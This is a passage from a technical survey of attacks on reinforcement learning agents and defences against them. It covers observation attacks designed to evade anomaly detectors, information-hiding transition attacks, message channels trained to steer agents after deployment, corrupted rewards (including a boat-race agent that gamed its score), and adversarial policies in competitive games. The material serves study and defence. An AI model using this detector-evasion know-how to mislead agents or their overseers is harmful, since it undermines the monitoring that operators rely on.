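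In CartPole, Franzmeyer and colleagues show the player a simulation that starts from the mirror image of the true state. A pole is as likely to start leaning left as right, so mirrored starts have the same distribution as real ones. When the real pole leans left, the player sees it leaning right and pushes the cart to the right. This steadies the simulated pole and topples the real one. The episode then ends while the player still sees an upright pole, which could reveal the attack, but too late to save that episode.

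Some environments allow no perfect attack. If the player knows its starting state and nothing afterwards is random, a faithful simulation produces the same observations as the real environment, so the player could detect any false observation.

The divergence is hard to compute for attacks that the manipulator has to learn, because the probability of a sequence of false reports is an average over all the sequences of true states that could have produced it. Jain's master's thesis, *Illusory Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), extended the exact formula to only two time steps. The 2024 version of *Illusory Attacks* instead uses an estimate that is easier to compute. It averages the logarithms of the reports' probabilities, rather than taking the logarithm of their average as the exact formula does.

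That estimate is too high on average, which makes it conservative, but it can be badly wrong. In the guessing game, it is zero only for reports independent of the true state, like the random reports in the table. It is infinite for honest reports and for the most harmful undetectable attack. A manipulator that relied on it would choose a weaker attack, which leaves the naive player with 5/9 instead of 1/3.

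### Results on simulated robots

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their attacks on CartPole, Pendulum (swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there) and two simulated running robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah. In the earlier version of the paper, the detector was a small neural network that predicted each observation from the previous observation and action. It flagged an episode when a prediction error exceeded a threshold, which the researchers chose to give a false-alarm rate of 3%.

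The table gives the player's average reward, with the share of episodes flagged in brackets. The distance-bounded attack is a learned SA-MDP attack. Both this attack and the learned illusory attack had a perturbation budget of 0.2, on observations scaled to a maximum of 1. The perfect attack had no limit on perturbation size.

| Task | No attack | Distance-bounded attack | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
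|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (97.7%) | −1,170 (4.9%) | −1,205 (3.6%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (97.1%) | −179 (4.7%) | 6 (3.3%) |
| Hopper | 958 (3.4%) | −762 (95.6%) | −158 (3.5%) | 679 (3.2%) |

The learned illusory attack causes most of the damage that the distance-bounded attack does, but the detector flags it barely more often than normal play. The perfect attack reduces the Hopper player's reward by only 29%. However, mirroring the start is just one of many undetectable attacks and is not necessarily the most harmful.

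No detector that sees only observations and actions can improve on the low detection rate for the perfect illusory attack. The learned illusory attack only has to keep its inconsistencies smaller than the detector's prediction errors. The detector tested had just two hidden layers of ten units each, so a more accurate model might catch this attack.

The 2024 version used a stronger published detector, also set for 3% false alarms, and ran 200 episodes for each of five random seeds. It again caught nearly all the distance-bounded attacks and very few of the illusory ones. Franzmeyer and colleagues then gave the manipulator no credit for episodes in which the detector raised the alarm, and on this measure illusory attacks did much better than the distance-bounded ones. The adjustment assumes that the player can respond safely to an alarm. A factory robot can usually stop, but a drone in mid-air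 may not be able to.

Robust training offered limited protection when the budget was large. Randomised smoothing, which adds noise to the player's observations, improved performance under attack by an average of 61% at a budget of 0.05 and 15% at 0.2. ATLA, the alternating training described earlier, improved it by an average of 10% and 8% respectively.

### Could people tell?

Ten graduate-level students each judged 42 clips, 18 of Pendulum lasting 100 frames and 24 of CartPole lasting 10 frames. They first watched a clip without an attack, then said for each new clip whether it showed the same system. Nobody told them the study was about attacks.

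| Clips | Judged different, Pendulum | Judged different, CartPole | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 31.5% | 37.0% | 34.2% |
| Illusory attack | 37.0% | 27.7% | 32.4% |
| Distance-bounded attack (SA-MDP) | 96.3% | 66.7% | 81.4% |
| A second distance-bounded attack | not tested | 83.3% | 83.3% |

The students clearly noticed the distance-bounded attacks. Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that the students could not distinguish illusory attacks from normal play, but the evidence for this is weaker. The percentages for each task are multiples of 1/54, which suggests nine sets of answers to six clips each, rather than ten sets. That makes about 108 judgements of each kind of clip, which gives the difference between illusory and normal clips only to within about 13 percentage points, even treating all the judgements as independent. The students also rejected a third of the genuine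 clips. An engineer who knew the system and watched for longer might do better.

### Newer attacks and detectors

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that illusory attacks do not scale to images. Their attack, SHIFT, uses an image generator to produce realistic frames that plausibly follow the ones the player has already seen. One version removes a pedestrian from a car's camera view. Another shows the car an imaginary drive in which it has already passed the crossing. They report that SHIFT breaks existing defences, including the most sophisticated, and cuts rewards by more than half. Its realistic frames contain no pixel noise for the image-cleaning defence described earlier to remove.

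SHIFT's formal condition is much weaker than matching the honest distribution, since each false frame only has to be *possible* given the recent ones. Constant lying in the guessing game meets this condition because either report is possible in any round, yet a few dozen rounds would expose it. *CIVA* (2026), which studies attacks on agents that plan with a learned visual model, uses for comparison a simplified illusory attack that penalizes the distance between the false frame and a single predicted frame. This penalty can also miss unusual statistics. If the predictor always forecasts "2", the more likely report, a manipulator that always reports "2" incurs no penalty.

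Most work on detectors has dealt with faults. *DEEDEE* (2025) uses two statistics to detect unusual behaviour, whereas an earlier detector used hundreds of hand-crafted features. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), motivated by sensor malfunctions, disturbances and slow changes in the environment, compares detectors on several types of anomaly and measures how long each detector takes to react.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) included a fault that preserves how often each sensor value occurs but destroys the order of the values and the links between sensors, so counting values would not reveal it. Another of its anomalies appears only under certain conditions, and a detector that takes the player's actions into account gets a much clearer signal.

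Such detectors should hinder manipulators whose simulations are imperfect. But a detector's success on sensor faults is weak evidence that it will catch an illusory attack, because dual ascent trains the attack to adapt to the detector, which a broken sensor does not do.

### What the manipulator needs

Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the manipulator can sample the player's policy. They trained each learned attack for three million steps against a fixed player, far more than an outsider could expect to get. The mirror attack needs no training, because the manipulator only has to see the player's actions and know how the environment works. The manipulator therefore needs access to the policy mainly to find the most harmful deception.

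*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attacker that prepares using only recordings of safe behaviour, which may come from a different robot than the one it will attack. The attack limits how far observations can be changed but does not require their statistics to stay the same, so the paper does not show that an attacker with so little information could stay statistically hidden.

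The other main assumption is that the player sees no trustworthy reward at deployment. This matters a great deal in the guessing game, where a naive player expects to win every round. If it could see its rewards, its first loss would prove that something is wrong. Under the most harmful undetectable attack it wins with probability 1/3, so the attack would have a 1/27 chance of going unnoticed for three rounds. Franzmeyer and colleagues reply that rewards in many environments are rare or delayed and reveal little about the current state. That is often true during an episode, but over many deployments an operator who can count crashes or failed deliveries would eventually see the damage.

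### A second, untampered sensor

Suppose the player in the guessing game also has a sensor that reads the state correctly 60% of the time, and the manipulator cannot see or alter its readings. Used alone, the sensor is too inaccurate to improve the player's guarantee, because guessing 2 remains best whatever it reads. But comparing its readings with the reports exposes the attack. Honest reports agree with the sensor 60% of the time, while reports under the most harmful attack that would be undetectable without the sensor agree with it only 47% of the time.

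The manipulator cannot fix this by choosing different lies. If the sensor is right with probability c, reports that preserve both their own frequencies and their agreement with the sensor must satisfy b(1 − 2c) = 0. Unless c is exactly 1/2, b must be 0, which means the manipulator reports honestly. Any sensor that carries some information therefore makes every harmful attack detectable, given enough rounds. *Detecting Arbitrary Attacks Using Continuous Secured Side Information in Wireless Networks* (2017) proves a related result for messages passed on by an untrusted relay and gives a necessary and sufficient condition on the channels for detection.

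A better sensor also helps the player act. If the sensor is right 85% of the time, the player can ignore the reports, follow the sensor and earn 0.85 against any manipulator.

The 60% sensor's reading must stay secret from the manipulator. A manipulator that sees it before choosing a lie can adjust its lies to each reading, reproduce all the honest frequencies and again hold a naive player to 1/3. Cryptographic protection is also no substitute for a truthful source. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) gives the example of a phone that deliberately creates a poor radio signal and then reports it accurately to the network. The report passes every security check, but the network's control system is responding to conditions that an attacker arranged.

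Franzmeyer and colleagues tried this kind of protection in CartPole by leaving some readings untouched. A player that had trained against illusory attacks scored 182 with true readings of the pole but only 16 with true readings of the cart. A player without that training had never learned to rely on the true readings over the others, and it scored about 10 and 9 in the same two tests.

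## Corrupting what a learner perceives during training

The attacks described so far mostly target a player whose policy is already fixed. While a player is still learning, false observations shape the policy itself, so the damage can outlast the manipulation. A learner is also less able to defend itself, because many of the earlier defences require the player to know how the environment works, which a learner is still trying to find out.

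### Lies that carry no information

A player that knows its opponent always lies can reverse each report, which in the guessing game brings its earnings back to 1. In *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Lu, Lai and Xu raise this objection to most earlier attacks on training, which replace the environment's transition probabilities (its kernel) with one fixed false kernel. A player that knows the replacement rule may be able to work out the true kernel. With their own attack, they aim to deny the player the information it would need to do this.

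They measure what a false observation gives away by its mutual information with the truth. The entropy of an unknown X, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is the player's uncertainty about X in bits. If H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once the player has seen Y, the mutual information is

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

In the guessing game, the state has an entropy of 0.918 bits. Honest reports and constant lies both remove all of this uncertainty, so they carry the same information, while a report chosen by a coin toss removes none. A report can carry information and still be useless. The most harmful undetectable attack in the previous section carries about 0.25 bits, yet a player that knows the attack's rule earns only 2/3.

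The random-kernel attack works as follows.

1. The true kernel X comes from a known prior distribution and stays the same in training and deployment.
2. The manipulator draws a false kernel Y with probability P(Y | X) and keeps it for the whole of training.
3. The player trains in Y. It knows the prior and the manipulator's rule, so it can work out the probability of each true kernel given Y, and it picks the policy with the lowest expected regret.
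4. The player then has to act in X.

The manipulator chooses the rule P(Y | X) that minimises I(X; Y) within a budget for the expected cost of the deception.

Lu, Lai and Xu give an example from air defence. Side B sends probing drones to find out whether side A has an unlimited air defence system, and at first considers both possibilities equally likely. Before the probing begins, A tosses a coin. If A has the system, the coin decides whether to use it on all the probes or on none. If A has no such system, the coin decides whether to borrow one for the duration. Since the coin determines what B sees in either case, B's odds stay even.

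Keeping to one false kernel matters when the manipulator can only partly conceal the truth. Suppose A misleads B with probability 0.3. If A decides at random just once, before training, whether to mislead B, then B stays 70% sure of the truth however many drones it sends. B could work out the truth by counting the different results if A decided afresh for each drone.

### How much the player must lose

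Suppose that every possible kernel has a different optimal policy, and that using any other policy costs more than ε from at least one starting state. Let Pe be the probability that even the best method of guessing X from Y gets it wrong. Lu, Lai and Xu prove that the player's expected regret R, measured from the worst starting state under each kernel, satisfies

R ≥ ε · Pe.

The proof uses the player's policy as a guess at the true kernel, since the optimal policy for that kernel identifies it. The player therefore cannot find the optimal policy more often than the best guesser finds the true kernel, and each time the player fails, its policy falls at least ε short of the optimal value.

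Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns a lack of information into a lower limit on Pe. With N possible kernels,

H(Pe) + Pe log₂ N ≥ H(X) − I(X; Y),

where H(Pe) is the entropy of an event with probability Pe. Take four equally likely kernels and an attack that carries no information. The right-hand side is 2 bits and log₂ 4 is 2, so the condition becomes H(Pe) + 2Pe ≥ 2. The smallest value that meets it is Pe = 1/2, which gives R ≥ ε/2. The actual error probability is higher, since a guess among four equal possibilities is wrong three times out of four, so R is at least 3ε/4.

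The main experiment has three states, three actions and two equally likely kernels, which differ in where each action leads. Only staying in the third state gives a high reward, 0.95 per step, and γ is 0.9. Under an attack that carries no information, Lu, Lai and Xu report a regret of 3.84 for the player's best policy, about 44.3% of its value without an attack. The smallest loss from a mistake is about 0.77 and Pe is 1/2, so the bound is far from tight here, guaranteeing a regret of only about 0.38.

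They also counted each deception against the manipulator's budget, at 1.5 for passing off the first kernel as the second and 2 for the reverse. The regret rose with the budget and peaked at a budget of about 0.71. Hiding the kernel completely takes a budget of at least 0.75 on average, and the manipulator does it without randomness, by showing the second kernel every time. Because the observation is then the same whichever kernel is true, the player cannot infer the true kernel from it, and a random observation would hide it no better.

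On a grid of 12 cells, where the manipulator changed how often moves went astray, a learner had more regret under a random attack than under a fixed one. However, the comparison is biased towards the random attack, because the learner could reverse the fixed attack but under the random one followed the policy it had learned as if the false transition kernel were true.

### Ways around the attack

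The attack is "invincible" only in a limited sense. Even if it prevents the player from learning anything during training, the player's loss depends on how much it knew beforehand. For example, if one of four kernels has a prior probability of 0.97, the player can adopt the optimal policy for that kernel and be right 97% of the time.

The player may also learn after deployment. Lu, Lai and Xu restrict it to policies that depend only on the current state, but in their three-state example each action leads to different states under the two kernels, so the player can identify the true kernel after its first move. Based on their table of rewards, the expected regret of a player that then switches to the right policy is about 0.74, or 8% of its value without an attack, instead of 44%. Switching does not help a player that moves only once, such as a side that launches all its drones at once.

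Lu, Lai and Xu suggest an easy way to carry out the attack using only false observations. Before training, the manipulator picks a random relabelling of the states and applies it throughout. With three states, there are six possible relabellings. If the player initially considers all six relabelled versions of a kernel equally likely, it learns nothing from the version it observes about which one is true, and the manipulator doesn't need to know the kernel.

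This fails if anything else distinguishes the states. Suppose the manipulator in the guessing game tosses a coin once and, depending on the result, swaps the two labels in every round or in none. State 2 occurs twice as often as state 1, so the player can take the more frequent report to mean state 2. After 100 rounds, the chance that this is wrong is below 1 in 1,000. To hide the state, the manipulator has to choose its lie at random again in each round.

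Rewards can reveal the true states even faster. As Lu, Lai and Xu describe the relabelling attack, the learner still records the true rewards. In their test, these lie between 1 and 1.3 in the first state, 2 and 2.3 in the second, and 3 and 3.3 in the third. A player that knows the reward table can therefore identify the true state from a single reward and undo the relabelling.

### Messages that hide nothing

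A manipulator can influence some learners without concealing anything. In *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2023) study a manipulator that can only append a message to the true observation. They call the model a Cheap Talk MDP, after the economists' term for costless messages. In state s the player sees the pair (s, f(s)), where f is a fixed function the manipulator chose. The message affects neither the rewards nor the transitions, and the manipulator sees neither the player's actions nor its parameters. Real examples might include a billboard in the background of driving footage, or tags on the items in a recommender system.

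A player that stores its policy in a table is immune to corrupted messages. The table has a separate entry for each pair of state and message, but in state s the player only ever sees the message f(s), so it uses one entry per state. Changing f changes which entry that is. If all the entries for a state start equal, the player learns the same things in the same order whatever the messages are.

A neural network uses the same parameters for every state, so learning about one state changes its output in others. A linear learner provides a simple example of how messages can exploit this. When it corrects an error at input x, its prediction at another input x′ changes in proportion to the inner product x · x′. Suppose two states have separate indicator inputs, so that correcting one prediction would not affect the other, and the manipulator appends the number 2 to both inputs. The inner product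 of the two inputs is then 4, and that of either input with itself is 5, so a correction of 0.5 in one state moves the prediction in the other by 0.4. If the messages are 2 and −2, the other prediction moves by 0.4 in the opposite direction.

Lu and colleagues find harmful messages for real networks using meta-learning, which here means learning how to influence another learner. They try many slightly different versions of f, train a player from scratch with each, and score each version by the player's average reward over its whole training. They then adjust f towards the versions that did the most harm. In CartPole, this took 8,388,608 training runs, which four graphics processors completed in two hours.

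The messages were small additions to the observation.

| Task | Numbers in the true observation | Numbers in the message |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 2 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 2 |
| Reacher (a robot arm) | 10 | 4 |
| Breakout (simplified) | 400 | 32 |

In all four tasks, players that received the harmful messages learned much worse than players that received random messages or zeros. Lu and colleagues show this with learning curves averaged over ten new players per task. They also trained messages to help the player, and these made it learn faster.

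To see how the harm came about, they divided each CartPole player's experience into ten parts, from early to late in an episode, and compared the changes each part would make to the network. What the player learned from early steps worked against what it learned from late ones when the messages were harmful, but the two reinforced each other when the messages were helpful. This pattern fits the linear example, although it does not prove that interference caused all of the harm.

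Lu and colleagues prove that a learner guaranteed to reach an optimal policy in any MDP keeps that guarantee in a Cheap Talk MDP, where messages can only slow its learning. Practical neural-network learners have no such guarantee, and the CartPole players received only 32 rounds of updates, so the experiments don't show how many would have recovered with more training. Players did learn to ignore a rival manipulator that adapted its messages to their current policy during training but did not plan for how that policy would develop.

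### Taking control after training

The manipulator can also use messages during training to prepare the player for later control. Lu and colleagues trained two message functions together. The first is used while the player learns its ordinary task, and makes the player's actions depend on the messages. The second is used at deployment, where it is given a goal chosen by the manipulator and sends messages that steer the player towards it. The goals were to bring the cart to a random point, hold the pendulum at a random angle, and make the robot arm reach for a different target.

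The second function had one attempt at each newly trained player, with no practice on that player, yet it came close to the performance of an agent that controlled the cart, pendulum or arm directly and had trained for the manipulator's goal. The learned training messages mattered in the robot-arm task. When players had trained with random messages instead, even a manipulator that could practise on the finished player fell short of the best performance. In Pendulum, the learned messages made players respond to later messages with a wide range of actions, and ten separately trained players responded in nearly the same way.

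The simplest defence is to delete the message channel, which loses no information the player needs because the rest of the observation is true and complete. However, it is hard to know which inputs to delete, because the messages are functions of the state and so look relevant to the task. Lu and colleagues recommend using knowledge of the task to filter out inputs that outsiders could control. They also suggest checking for unusual inputs at deployment, when the messages no longer follow the function that the player trained with.

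### False rewards

A learner also perceives its rewards, and these can be false even when nobody manipulates them. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a player that was supposed to win a boat race. It learned to score highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, and it lost every race. The paper also gives the hypothetical example of a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the maximum reward.

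In a corrupt-reward MDP, each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1. The player sees the state correctly but observes the reward as C(s, Ṙ(s)), where the corruption function C may depend on the state. The player's regret is how much less true reward it collects than it would if it knew the true rewards.

Everitt and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem for this model. If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, where a state with true reward x has true reward 1 − x and a different corruption function makes the observed rewards the same. The player cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step.

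For example, suppose the robot can stay in the shower or the kitchen, the true reward is 1 in one room and 0 in the other, and its observations are consistent with either room being the good one. If it spends a fraction p of its time in the shower, its regret per step is p if the kitchen is the good room and 1 − p if the shower is. The larger of these is at least 1/2, and always staying in one room risks a regret of 1 per step.

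Limiting the number of corrupt states does not by itself solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues consider easy environments where the player can reach any state and stay there, many states have high rewards, and at most two states are corrupt. One ideal Bayesian player maximises observed reward, while another treats observed rewards as evidence and maximises expected true reward. With n states that could be corrupt, both can suffer a long-run regret of 1 − 1/n per step, or 0.99 if n is 100. This is because each player settles on a favourite state after exploring, and there is always another world with the same observations in which that state has the lowest true reward and some other state has the highest.

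### Evidence from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a player learns the reward of a state only by being in that state, so it gets no evidence from elsewhere that a corrupt state's reward is inflated. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider "decoupled" feedback, in which the player can also learn about a state's reward from other states. For example, the shower robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether showering is useful.

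Suppose that at most q states give false information. The player can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. In the second case it takes a majority vote. With q = 1 and three states, for example, at least two give the correct reward. If either condition holds for every reward, the average regret of the Bayesian player that pursues true reward falls to zero over time. Watching a human may not be enough, because the human's actions mostly reveal the value of states within easy reach, and the player may misread those actions in a corrupt state.

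Without such feedback, the player can protect itself by optimising less. A quantilising player explores every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold. In the easy environments, with n states of which q are corrupt, the best threshold limits long-run regret to 1 − (1 − √(q/n))² per step. If 1 of 1,000 states is corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97 and at least 31 states pass it. The player has at most about a 3% chance of picking the corrupt one, and its regret is at most about 0.06. If 10% of states are corrupt, the limit is 0.53, so this method only works well when corruption is rare.

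### Learning when the observed states are false

All the existing guarantees for learners depend on the learner seeing something true. (Learners that see the state correctly while an opponent changes the transitions, as in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026), are the subject of a later section.)

Some defences use the true states in training and face false ones only when choosing actions. Venkatesh and colleagues point out that Q-learning with the ordinary target then converges to the optimal Q-function if γ is below 1 and the learner tries every action in every state often enough. However, this Q-function is optimal for a world without a manipulator, and learning with the pessimistic target described earlier may not converge.

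*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) studies learning when some feedback is false. The learner sees its current state and action correctly. With a small probability ε_R, the manipulator may then replace the reward with any number, and with probability ε_S it may replace the next state with any other. Even a few false rewards can make an ordinary average badly wrong. If 1% of rewards become −1,000,000, the average falls by about 10,000, even though true rewards in one of the paper's tests averaged at most 10.

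Their learner collects rewards in batches. For each state and action, it uses half of the batch to set upper and lower cut-offs, moves any reward in the other half that lies beyond a cut-off back to it, and then averages. It treats its estimates of future value similarly and updates the Q-function once per batch. After T samples, the error consists of one part that shrinks like 1/√T and another that never disappears. The lasting part grows with the larger of

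ε_S/(1 − γ)² and √ε_R/(1 − γ).

With 1% corruption of each kind, both expressions equal 1 when γ is 0.9, but they equal 100 and 10 when γ is 0.99. False states can therefore become the greater problem when the player plans far ahead. It does not matter how far the false values are from the true ones. If only the rewards are false, no algorithm can reduce the lasting error by more than a constant factor. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025), which covers only false rewards, the corresponding error was larger when the learner rarely tried some actions.

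This manipulator is weak in two ways. It chooses what to say, but it can lie only at random times. The learner also always sees its current state correctly, so in one continuous run it could see the true next state by waiting a step. The trimming method works only if fewer than about 8% of rewards are false, although Maity and Mitra's simulations also gave good results at 20%.

Single-round problems are much easier if the learner sees its true score. The guessing game has four fixed ways to respond to the two reports. A standard algorithm for repeated choices does nearly as well on average as the best of the four, even though it receives only the results of the choices it makes. One of the four is to always guess 2, so in the long run the learner averages at least about 2/3 whatever the manipulator does. *Learning to Attack* (2026) studies a related problem in which an attacker slightly alters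 the information a learner receives before each choice. If altering this information by one unit changes the expected reward of any option by at most L, an alteration of size ε can change the difference between two options' expected rewards by at most 2Lε, so the attacker can reverse only close decisions.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) comes closer to the general problem. The learner does not know the environment, sees only part of the state, and faces an opponent that adapts to its recent policies. Arora measures policy regret, which compares the learner with the best fixed policy, accounting for how the opponent would have responded to it. Regret over T episodes grows roughly like √T, so 100 times as many episodes cuts the average regret per episode by about a factor of 10. Arora also proves that no algorithm can improve on √T growth.

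The guarantee requires the opponent to have a limited memory and to respond smoothly to changes in the learner's policy. It also requires any difference between possible environments to show up within a few of the learner's observations. A manipulator that can send the same report in every state violates this last condition. Rewards in Arora's model also depend on what the learner observes. If a manipulator falsified those observations, the learner would be maximising false rewards, which is the problem Everitt and colleagues describe.

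For learners that train on stored data, the evidence is experimental. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) reports that even a method designed to be robust loses a lot of performance when the observations in the data are corrupt. The paper recovers some of the loss by favouring solutions that change little when the network's parameters are slightly altered. *ADG* (2025) instead trains a diffusion model, a type of model also used to generate images, on the data to find and repair corrupt records.

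None of these results covers a learner that must learn how a multi-step environment works from reports that a strategic manipulator can falsify at every step. The random-kernel attack rules out a general guarantee of matching the best policy for the true environment. A more realistic goal is to match the value that a fully informed player could secure against the same manipulator. Kaplowitz and colleagues compute that value for small games, but their method needs the transition probabilities and perturbation sets from the start.

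## Misleading a player by acting in a shared environment

Many manipulators can't tamper with a player's sensors or data, but they can change what it observes by acting in the environment they share. For example, a pedestrian can step into a car's camera view, and a trader can place orders that show up in a rival program's price data. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) asked whether such ordinary actions are enough to make a well-trained player fail. They use "adversarial policy" to mean a way of acting that wins by exploiting a particular player's weaknesses rather than by playing the game well.

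### Robots that win by lying down

Gleave and colleagues used games between two simulated robots. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout, and in sumo the last robot standing wins. Each robot observes its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints.

The players had trained by self-play, against earlier versions of their opponents, for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze each player and trained a manipulator against it for 20 million steps, or 1.5 to 2.9% of the player's training. The manipulator could observe the player's actions but had no access to its network. Because the player's policy was fixed, the manipulator faced an ordinary MDP, as in the attacks on fixed policies described earlier.

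As the blocker in You Shall Not Pass, the manipulator won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the normal blocker. It never stood up but lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without any contact. In humanoid sumo, where falling loses the game, the manipulator knelt in the centre of the ring. One player fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the manipulator won only 62% and 45% of games, less than the best normal opponents did.

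Strange behaviour alone was not enough. Opponents that moved at random or stayed limp won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and sumo, but 30 to 50% in Kick and Defend.

### The masking test

To find out how the manipulator won, Gleave and colleagues kept the runner from seeing its opponent. They replaced the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical starting position and changed nothing else.

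| Blocker in You Shall Not Pass | Blocker's wins, runner sees it | Blocker's wins, runner blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Manipulator | 86% | 1% |

The manipulator used the same policy in both tests. If it had been winning by getting in the runner's way, the runner would not have done better when blinded. So in this game, the attack worked through what the runner saw.

An ideal reasoner can ignore extra information, so having it never worsens its average performance. The trained runner, however, did much worse with the extra information. Gleave and colleagues suspect that players become more vulnerable as the opponent controls more of what they observe. As evidence, they point out that the attack was weaker in sumo between four-legged robots, where 15 numbers describe the opponent's position, than between humanoids, where 24 do. But a four-legged robot is presumably also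 harder to topple, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of how much the opponent controls.

### True observations and wrong inferences

What the runner saw was accurate, but it responded wrongly. The same can happen in a penalty kick. Suppose every goalkeeper in a kicker's training dives to the side it leans towards. The kicker learns to shoot the other way and always scores. Against a new goalkeeper that leans left and dives right, the kicker sees the lean correctly, shoots right and never scores. A kicker that ignores the lean and picks a side at random scores half the time against any goalkeeper.

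That random kicker is playing its part of a Nash equilibrium, and in a zero-sum game no opponent can exploit such a player. The runner and the normal blocker were not in equilibrium. If they had been, no other blocker could have beaten the runner more than 47% of the time, but the manipulator beat it 86% of the time.

The main difference from false state reports is that the manipulator here is just another opponent in the original game, so an equilibrium player's policy already accounts for it. False reports can hide facts the player needs, so even an equilibrium player may get less reward than it would with honest reports. The robots do not observe each other's velocities, so an equilibrium policy might need memory. The weakness is in the trained policy, and better training could in principle remove it.

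As a defense, Gleave and colleagues continued training the runner against the manipulator. This cut the manipulator's win rate from 87% to around 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. Even when training mixed the two opponents, the normal blocker won 57% of games, up from 48%. The researchers then trained new manipulators against the improved runners, and these won at least as often as the original had. The new manipulators now lay where the runner would trip over them, so the extra training did seem to protect the runner from being confused without contact.

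### When hurting the player and winning are different goals

Many competitive games are not exactly zero-sum, so a manipulator that maximises its own reward does not necessarily minimise the player's. Both sides may lose points for a draw, or earn points along the way for gathering resources. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, therefore train the manipulator to maximise the difference

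V_M(π) − V_P(π),

where π is the manipulator's policy and V_M and V_P are the manipulator's and the player's expected rewards. Suppose one tactic earns both sides 3, while another earns the manipulator 1 and costs the player 2. A manipulator that cares only about its own reward picks the first, but the difference is 0 for the first and 3 for the second. In a zero-sum game V_P = −V_M, so the difference is 2V_M and the method has the same goal as the earlier one.

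The manipulator has to see the player's rewards as they arrive, which Guo and colleagues consider realistic because games usually display the score. It learns in small steps. For a new policy π′ close to the current π, they prove that

V_M(π′) − V_P(π′) ≥ L(π′) − C · KL(π, π′).

L estimates the new difference from the states that the old policy visits, C is a constant, and KL is the largest divergence between the two policies in any state. The two sides are equal when π′ = π, so any π′ that increases the right-hand side also increases the true difference. In the experiments, Guo and colleagues replaced the KL term with a rule that limits the size of each step and needs less computation, so the guarantee does not strictly apply there.

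The new objective made the largest difference in the strategy game StarCraft II, where the manipulator won 98% of games, compared with 31% for the method of Gleave and colleagues. Guo and colleagues also repeated the masking test with both methods. The table gives the percentage of games that the player won or drew.

| Game | Earlier method, player sees | Earlier method, player blinded | New method, player sees | New method, player blinded |
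|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 45 | 97 | 14 | 94 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 48 | 97 | 26 | 98 |
| Humanoid sumo | 65 | 68 | 53 | 67 |
| Four-legged sumo | 91 | 95 | 86 | 87 |
| StarCraft II | 64 | 98 | 2 | 24 |

Blinding protects the player in the first two games but helps much less in sumo, so not every adversarial policy works through the player's perception. In four-legged sumo, the new manipulator instead learned to jump out of the arena, because a robot that leaves without touching its opponent gets a draw. In StarCraft II, the manipulator still beat the blinded player about three times in four. This suggests that it had also become a stronger opponent, although a player that can't see its enemy is easier to beat.

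Retraining against the new, stronger manipulator protected players more broadly than retraining against the earlier one. In StarCraft II, a player retrained against the new manipulator won or drew 89% of games against it and 99% against the earlier one. A player retrained against the earlier manipulator won or drew only 4% of games against the new one. None of these scores comes from a manipulator trained to attack the retrained players.

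### Steering a learner through its partner

A manipulator can also act while the player is learning. In Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the manipulator controls the learner's partner during training and wants the learner to adopt a target policy. It would like to change the partner's usual behaviour as little as possible. With π₁ for the partner's policy, π₁⁰ for its usual one and π₂† for the target, the problem is to

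minimise Cost(π₁, π₁⁰), subject to: every deterministic policy within ε of the learner's best reply to π₁ agrees with π₂† in the states that the target policy visits.

The cost is the total amount by which the partner's action probabilities change. The margin ε allows for a learner that finds only a nearly optimal policy.

Mohammadi and colleagues illustrate the limits of the attack with a one-step game. The partner chooses a or b, and the learner earns 1 for matching that choice, 0 for a mismatch, and r for doing nothing. The partner normally plays a, and the manipulator wants the learner to do nothing.

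In an example with r = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, if the partner plays a with probability q, the learner earns q on average from a and 1 − q from b. Doing nothing earns 0.7, so it is better by the required margin only if both averages are at most 0.6. The smallest change that achieves this is q = 0.6, which changes the partner's probabilities of playing a and b by 0.4 each, or 0.8 in total. The learner then correctly learns to do nothing. When the partner goes back to always playing a, the learner keeps earning 0.7 when it could earn 1.

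If r is 0.55, the attack is impossible, because q and 1 − q cannot both be below 0.5. A manipulator that could falsify rewards would always succeed by raising the reward for doing nothing to 1.1.

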